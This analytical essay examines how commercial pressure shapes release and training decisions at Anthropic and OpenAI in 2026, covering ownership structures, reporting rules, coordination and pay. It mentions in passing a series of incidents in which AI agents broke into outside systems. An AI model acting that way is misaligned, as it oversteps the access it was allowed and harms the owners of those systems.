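Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (whose blog is cited earlier as thezvi) accepts this for some decisions but not others. The Mythos case fits this mixed assessment because capacity and customer relations, as well as safety, favoured a slow release.

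### Customers who break the rules

Anthropic also regularly loses revenue by enforcing its rules on how people may use Claude. According to The Indian Express, the company estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33.3 billion in revenue, or roughly twice Anthropic's operating profit for the second quarter.

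Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so it has a financial reason to investigate slowly. It told investors that it expected the percentage to fall as enforcement improved, but could not be sure how this would affect revenue and growth.

The figure overstates what safety costs Anthropic. A customer can break commercial terms by reselling access without permission, which may harm the company's business without endangering anyone. And when Anthropic has too little compute for all its customers, blocking one makes room for another. Enforcement will be a harder test of its safety commitments if it has spare capacity and slow growth, because no other buyer would be ready to replace a blocked customer.

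### Opus 5.5 and the call for a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS contrasts the release with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It also reports Anthropic's defence, from the launch announcement, that the call for a slower pace rested largely on its expectation that companies would soon be able to train models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic considered present safeguards insufficient for those models, but did not consider Opus 5.5 one of them.

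The explanation fits one of Amodei's two main reasons for concern. He had written that AI was becoming more capable faster than people were learning to control it, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His other reason was the series of incidents in which agents broke into outside systems. Those agents ran on existing models, so a rule that applies only to future models leaves that problem to ordinary safeguards.

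Drawing a line at full automation is also hard. METR's later assessment attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, although people were still directing the research. A model can therefore speed up frontier development long before it can replace a researcher, and Opus 5.5 may have done so. Amodei had also asked companies to improve their models more slowly, which most readers would take to include the next model.

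However, ten days is far too short to develop a model, so Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on Opus 5.5 before the essay appeared. Delaying the release would not have undone that work. Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models, so Anthropic did not break a commitment.

Anthropic passed up a chance to show restraint at a real cost when it launched Opus 5.5. Its run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, the first full month after the launch. If the model caused all of that increase, waiting another month would have cost roughly $800 million in sales. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic had also cut its prices. According to Dagens PS, Reuters saw the model as a response to the success of GPT-6 Astra. Competition is therefore a good explanation for the timing, even if Anthropic's distinction between present and future models was sincere.

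### The pledge on listing day

In its prospectus, Anthropic treated caution as a risk to shareholders. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress and that training pauses could delay revenue. thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

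On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei sounded much firmer. According to WPXI, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary", both in training its models and in releasing them, to be confident that they were safe and that people could still control them. The pledge covers training as well as release and has no exception for competition, and in that respect it goes further than the Responsible Scaling Policy of February. But Amodei set no test that outsiders could apply, and Anthropic alone decides when it is confident enough.

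The same day, Amodei compared AI's help with research to a machine that lets someone drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic's approach was to drive at only 90, which is still 50% faster than before, and use the rest of the gain to build the model properly. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be 120 miles an hour in his comparison. If Amodei meant the comparison at all literally, Anthropic would have had to slow down to match the pace he described.

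Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic would delay its next large training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage, from November to January. It also assigned more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

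This is more persuasive than the summer's pauses because no incident preceded it, so Anthropic was not simply repairing damage. Anthropic also acted alone, although thezvi had concluded from the prospectus a month earlier that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. If the next model would raise sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost nearly $1 billion at October's run rate, assuming the release slips by as much as the training does. Anthropic could recover some of that money by using the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

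Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it also doesn't support the fear that they will punish managers for every pause.

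The critic also doubts that this was a new sacrifice. Anthropic had disclosed in October that it had recently delayed pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. Both announcements concern pre-training, similar periods and the security of the weights, so they may well describe the same delay. If they do, Anthropic presented one decision to investors as a risk and later to the public as an example of leadership. This is not conclusive, because the later announcement also mentions alignment and higher standards.

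Outsiders can't check how long the delay is, because they never saw the original schedule. The prospectus gives some assurance, since a company can face lawsuits over false statements in it. Independent evaluators inside Anthropic could give more. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. This promise also weakened when keeping it had a commercial cost.

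Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Safety and security research is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use, and Anthropic's own staff will decide which research qualifies. If Anthropic trained such a model every 90 days, the wait would be a small sacrifice, because its capability researchers would be without the newest model about 16% of the time and could still use the previous one.

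## Whether ownership, reporting rules or agreements can reduce the pressure

Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic decided on the 2026 pauses themselves and were free to end them early. A more lasting remedy would have to change what pushes managers to hurry. That pressure comes from investors' votes, the need for new capital, compute contracts, rivals, and employees' shares. Changing who owns a company mainly addresses the pressure from votes, and the other pressures need different remedies.

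### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 with five classes of share, which Anthropic describes on the cover of its filing:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
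| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | No |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. The Class F share decides most shareholder resolutions and the election of any director whom the trust does not choose. It keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. The seven founders vote among themselves on how to use it, so any four of them can usually outvote all other shareholders. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

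Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares. Together, the founders therefore have about 61%.

The founders' special vote has no fixed end date. It begins to lapse once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* reports that a further 450 days must pass before Anthropic takes the share back. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors could replace only about a third of the board each year, and the trust could still choose most of it.

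Anthropic's first draft prospectus left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The company added the founders' share later. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the extra votes were meant to help protect Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders.

### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so the trust is the part of the company's structure furthest from commercial pressure. They include the head of a global health charity and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. But they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or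 replace the ones they had chosen. They also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves.

The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company shortly before the listing, when one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. A formal majority protects the company's mission only if the trust fills its seats with people willing to disagree with management.

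Accounts differ on who can overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. loops found no such power in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the October filing, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely by how many shares they have pledged to charity.

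If thezvi is right, outside investors can't remove Anthropic's trust on their own, but the people it is supposed to oversee can. This arrangement protects the company better against impatient shareholders than against founders and staff who have convinced themselves that speed serves the mission. Allocating votes according to charitable pledges is a sensible safeguard because it gives more say to employees who will keep less of the money.

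### What votes cannot protect against

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can defend a costly delay as part of their legal duty. But the law doesn't require them to give safety any particular weight, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not members of the public harmed by a model.

The founders' votes similarly stop shareholders from removing managers, whether they choose to go slowly or go too fast. A founder with secure votes can ignore shareholders even when their advice is good. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has long controlled Meta through special shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings.

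A company has to pay its suppliers no matter who controls it, so Amodei's warning about buying too much compute applies equally to a company whose founders can't lose a shareholder vote. Contracts that Anthropic can cancel at short notice, like its lease from SpaceX, reduce this pressure more than any class of shares does.

Investors can also refuse to buy new shares, or pay less for them. Suppose Anthropic wants to raise another $50 billion. At its first-day trading value of $1.75 trillion, it would have to sell a stake of about 3%. If investors disliked its caution and valued it at half as much, it would have to sell nearly 6%. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes either way, but existing shareholders' financial stakes would shrink more at the lower value.

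Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's legal status might lead some investors to value it less. There was little sign of this in November, although Anthropic had warned investors in its filing of decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors in technology companies are used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. That doesn't show that founder control helps, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on it.

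The founders' wealth still depends on the share price. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth roughly $280 million at the listing price, and kept some 240 million, worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $400 million personally and reduce the amount each gives away by $1.6 billion. The pledge weakens the selfish reason to protect the share price, but a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to protect it.

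### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. The cap limited how much investors could gain from an enormous success, but it had little effect on ordinary commercial pressure because investors still wanted to reach the cap.

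In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, it agreed in May 2025 to keep the non-profit in charge. It completed the conversion that October, removing the cap on investors' returns and giving them ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, along with a stake of about 26%.

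Under conditions set by the attorneys general, directors deciding a question of safety or security must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can also require changes to a model or stop its release. On paper, these conditions are stricter than the duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation, which would let directors weigh safety against profit.

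They are also hard to enforce. A director who worries that a delay would make a funding round fail can honestly argue that OpenAI needs the money to pursue its mission. When the change took effect, the foundation and the company had almost the same board members. The foundation also had a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, through a stake then worth about $130 billion.

OpenAI's need for capital also helped bring about its new structure. SoftBank's 2025 investment depended partly on the change, and the funding round could have shrunk by as much as half if OpenAI had not completed it that year. An expert quoted by Fortune thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it later had trouble listing at a reasonable valuation. Investors without votes can therefore still change a company's rules if the company needs their money badly enough.

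### Whether private companies have it easier

Sam Altman gave safety as his reason for keeping OpenAI private in 2026. Staying private meant the company didn't have to publish its accounts, but it still missed internal targets and had trouble raising money. Private investors can also make a payment conditional, as Amazon did, while ordinary holders of listed shares can't.

A listing can reduce the pressure to raise money while adding the pressure of quarterly reporting. Anthropic's share sale raised its reserves to more than $200 billion, so it may not need investors' approval again for some time, even though they now see its results every quarter. OpenAI is private and does not publish quarterly results, but it still needs new money, so it will probably be under more pressure from investors than Anthropic for the next year or two. This could reverse if Anthropic spends its reserves quickly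 or its employees come to depend on a rising share price.

### Reporting twice a year

On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting listed companies choose to publish one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to their annual report. One aim is to reduce short-term pressure, according to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*.

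The SEC's proposal had not become a rule by late November, and the SEC has given no date for a final version. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final versions of the SEC's current proposals in early 2027 but doubts that all of them will survive a change of president.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, defended half-yearly reporting by citing a biotechnology company that spends years developing a drug. Its quarterly report "basically says nothing", he said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump’s sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026), yet it must pay auditors and lawyers to prepare one. An AI company whose sales can grow by 45% in a quarter would have much more to report. Groups representing investment advisers and analysts object that half-yearly reports would widen gaps in what investors know, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly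 reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*.

Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third. With half-yearly reports, investors would have seen the third quarter only as part of the second half, and a good fourth quarter could have hidden the loss. Managers could then have bought compute or extended a test without having to explain one bad quarter. But outsiders would also have waited longer to learn that compute costs were growing faster than sales.

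But companies could still announce quarterly results voluntarily, as the law firm Fenwick points out, and lenders could still demand recent figures. AI companies also publish run rates at times of their choosing. If audited accounts became rarer, investors would probably pay more attention to run rates, which measure only sales. The reform could then reduce the pressure to show a quarterly profit but increase the pressure to show growth, which is more likely to make companies rush the next model.

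Britain's experience with interim reports also gives little reason to expect that changing official reporting dates alone would help much. The proposal would change nothing for OpenAI until the company goes public.

### Why companies would have to slow down together

Changing one company's ownership or reporting rules does not stop its customers from moving to a rival. An agreement among all the leading companies to delay their next models could, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

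Suppose two equally strong companies each decide whether to delay a model by a month. A company that delays alone loses $1 billion in sales to the other. If both delay, neither loses customers to the other, but each loses $0.2 billion because some sales come later. Each delay also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth $0.4 billion to each company. The table shows the result for the first company, in billions of dollars:

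| | Rival goes ahead | Rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| First company goes ahead | 0 | +1.4 |
| First company delays | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The first company gains by going ahead whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both go ahead and get nothing, although each would have gained $0.6 billion if both had delayed. These numbers are invented. A company would delay alone if the benefit from safety were large enough, and Anthropic's delay in November may have been such a case.

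Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies coordinate how fast they improve their models, and that governments cooperate internationally. The evaluators are the only part that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to adopt. They don't slow development themselves, but they could help companies coordinate by telling one company whether another was keeping its commitments.

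The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures might catch a careless decision, but they do not stop a rival from releasing a model first. The accord is also voluntary and has no legal force, so it does little to reduce the commercial pressure to hurry.

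### Competition law, enforcement and foreign rivals

An agreement to delay products looks much like a cartel. American law forbids competitors to restrict trade unreasonably, and courts have been reluctant to accept public safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. Customers could also be harmed, since companies that stop competing on quality may also stop competing on price.

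Companies can lawfully coordinate by sharing information about dangers, asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement, or lobbying together for a law that imposes the same delay on all of them. A law would be the safest option legally and would also bind companies that had refused to join. But Trump rejected new rules in September, so in 2026 no law required American companies to slow down, and they had no clear permission to agree to slow down among themselves.

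The other difficulty is cheating. In the example, a company gains most by going ahead while its rival keeps the agreement, so each needs evidence about what the other is doing. A large training run is hard to hide from an evaluator who can see how a company uses its compute, but smaller experiments that improve training methods are easier to pass off as safety work or product maintenance. Evaluators also have to be able to report what they find. A rival would be unlikely to slow down because of a conclusion it could not check, such as METR's on Anthropic. One remedy would be to let evaluators publish only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit, without revealing the company's methods.

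A purely American agreement would not bind foreign developers. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a six-week pause would let the open models' developers close about a third of the gap, provided they kept improving at the same speed. They might slow down, because followers learn from the leaders' products and would have less to copy.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause of a year than against one of six weeks. It also depends on which competitors the companies fear. A bank willing to switch from Claude to ChatGPT may refuse to send its data to a Chinese company, so an agreement covering only American companies could remove much of the commercial pressure but do less about national rivalry.

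### Changing how people are paid

Companies could reduce the pressure from employees' own shares by making staff hold them for longer, so that a model's later problems affect what staff earn. Suppose a manager has shares worth $1 million. Rushing a launch would raise the share price by 10%, but an accident two years later would leave it 30% below where it started. The manager would get $1.1 million by selling after six months, but only $700,000 if they had to wait three years and the accident happened.

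Making managers hold their shares longer discourages the rushed launch only if an accident is fairly likely. At a 20% chance of an accident, a manager who has to wait to sell can still expect $1.02 million from rushing, so rushing is more profitable. Delaying the launch becomes the better choice only if the chance exceeds 25%. Longer holding periods also make managers care about harm to shareholders, but not about harm to strangers that doesn't affect the share price. They might do more to help research with slow returns, since Edmans and colleagues found that companies cut investment when their chief executives' shares were about to vest.

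Most of Anthropic's share awards have no safety condition. Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, tied a third of the individual part of its top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity in 2024, after serious security breaches. This is only a partial example of linking pay to safety, because cybersecurity is narrower than AI safety and Microsoft's board still has to judge how well the work went.

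In the two-task model, a company rewards only what it can measure. A safety bonus helps with this problem if the company can find a good measure of safety, but a bad measure can be worse than none. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year an explosion on the rig killed eleven people. Its formula relied on the rate and potential severity of incidents, and by that measure the company had its best year ever for safety. The executives later gave the money to the victims' families.

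An AI company that rewarded teams for having few incidents would give staff a reason not to report small ones. Rewarding them for finding faults would be better, although they might then report many trivial faults and neglect the obscure ones that take months to find. The simplest reform may be to pay the people who can stop a launch a fixed salary and no shares, so that they gain nothing from the launch. Anthropic's trust already works on this principle, but its members choose directors and don't decide whether a model is safe to release.
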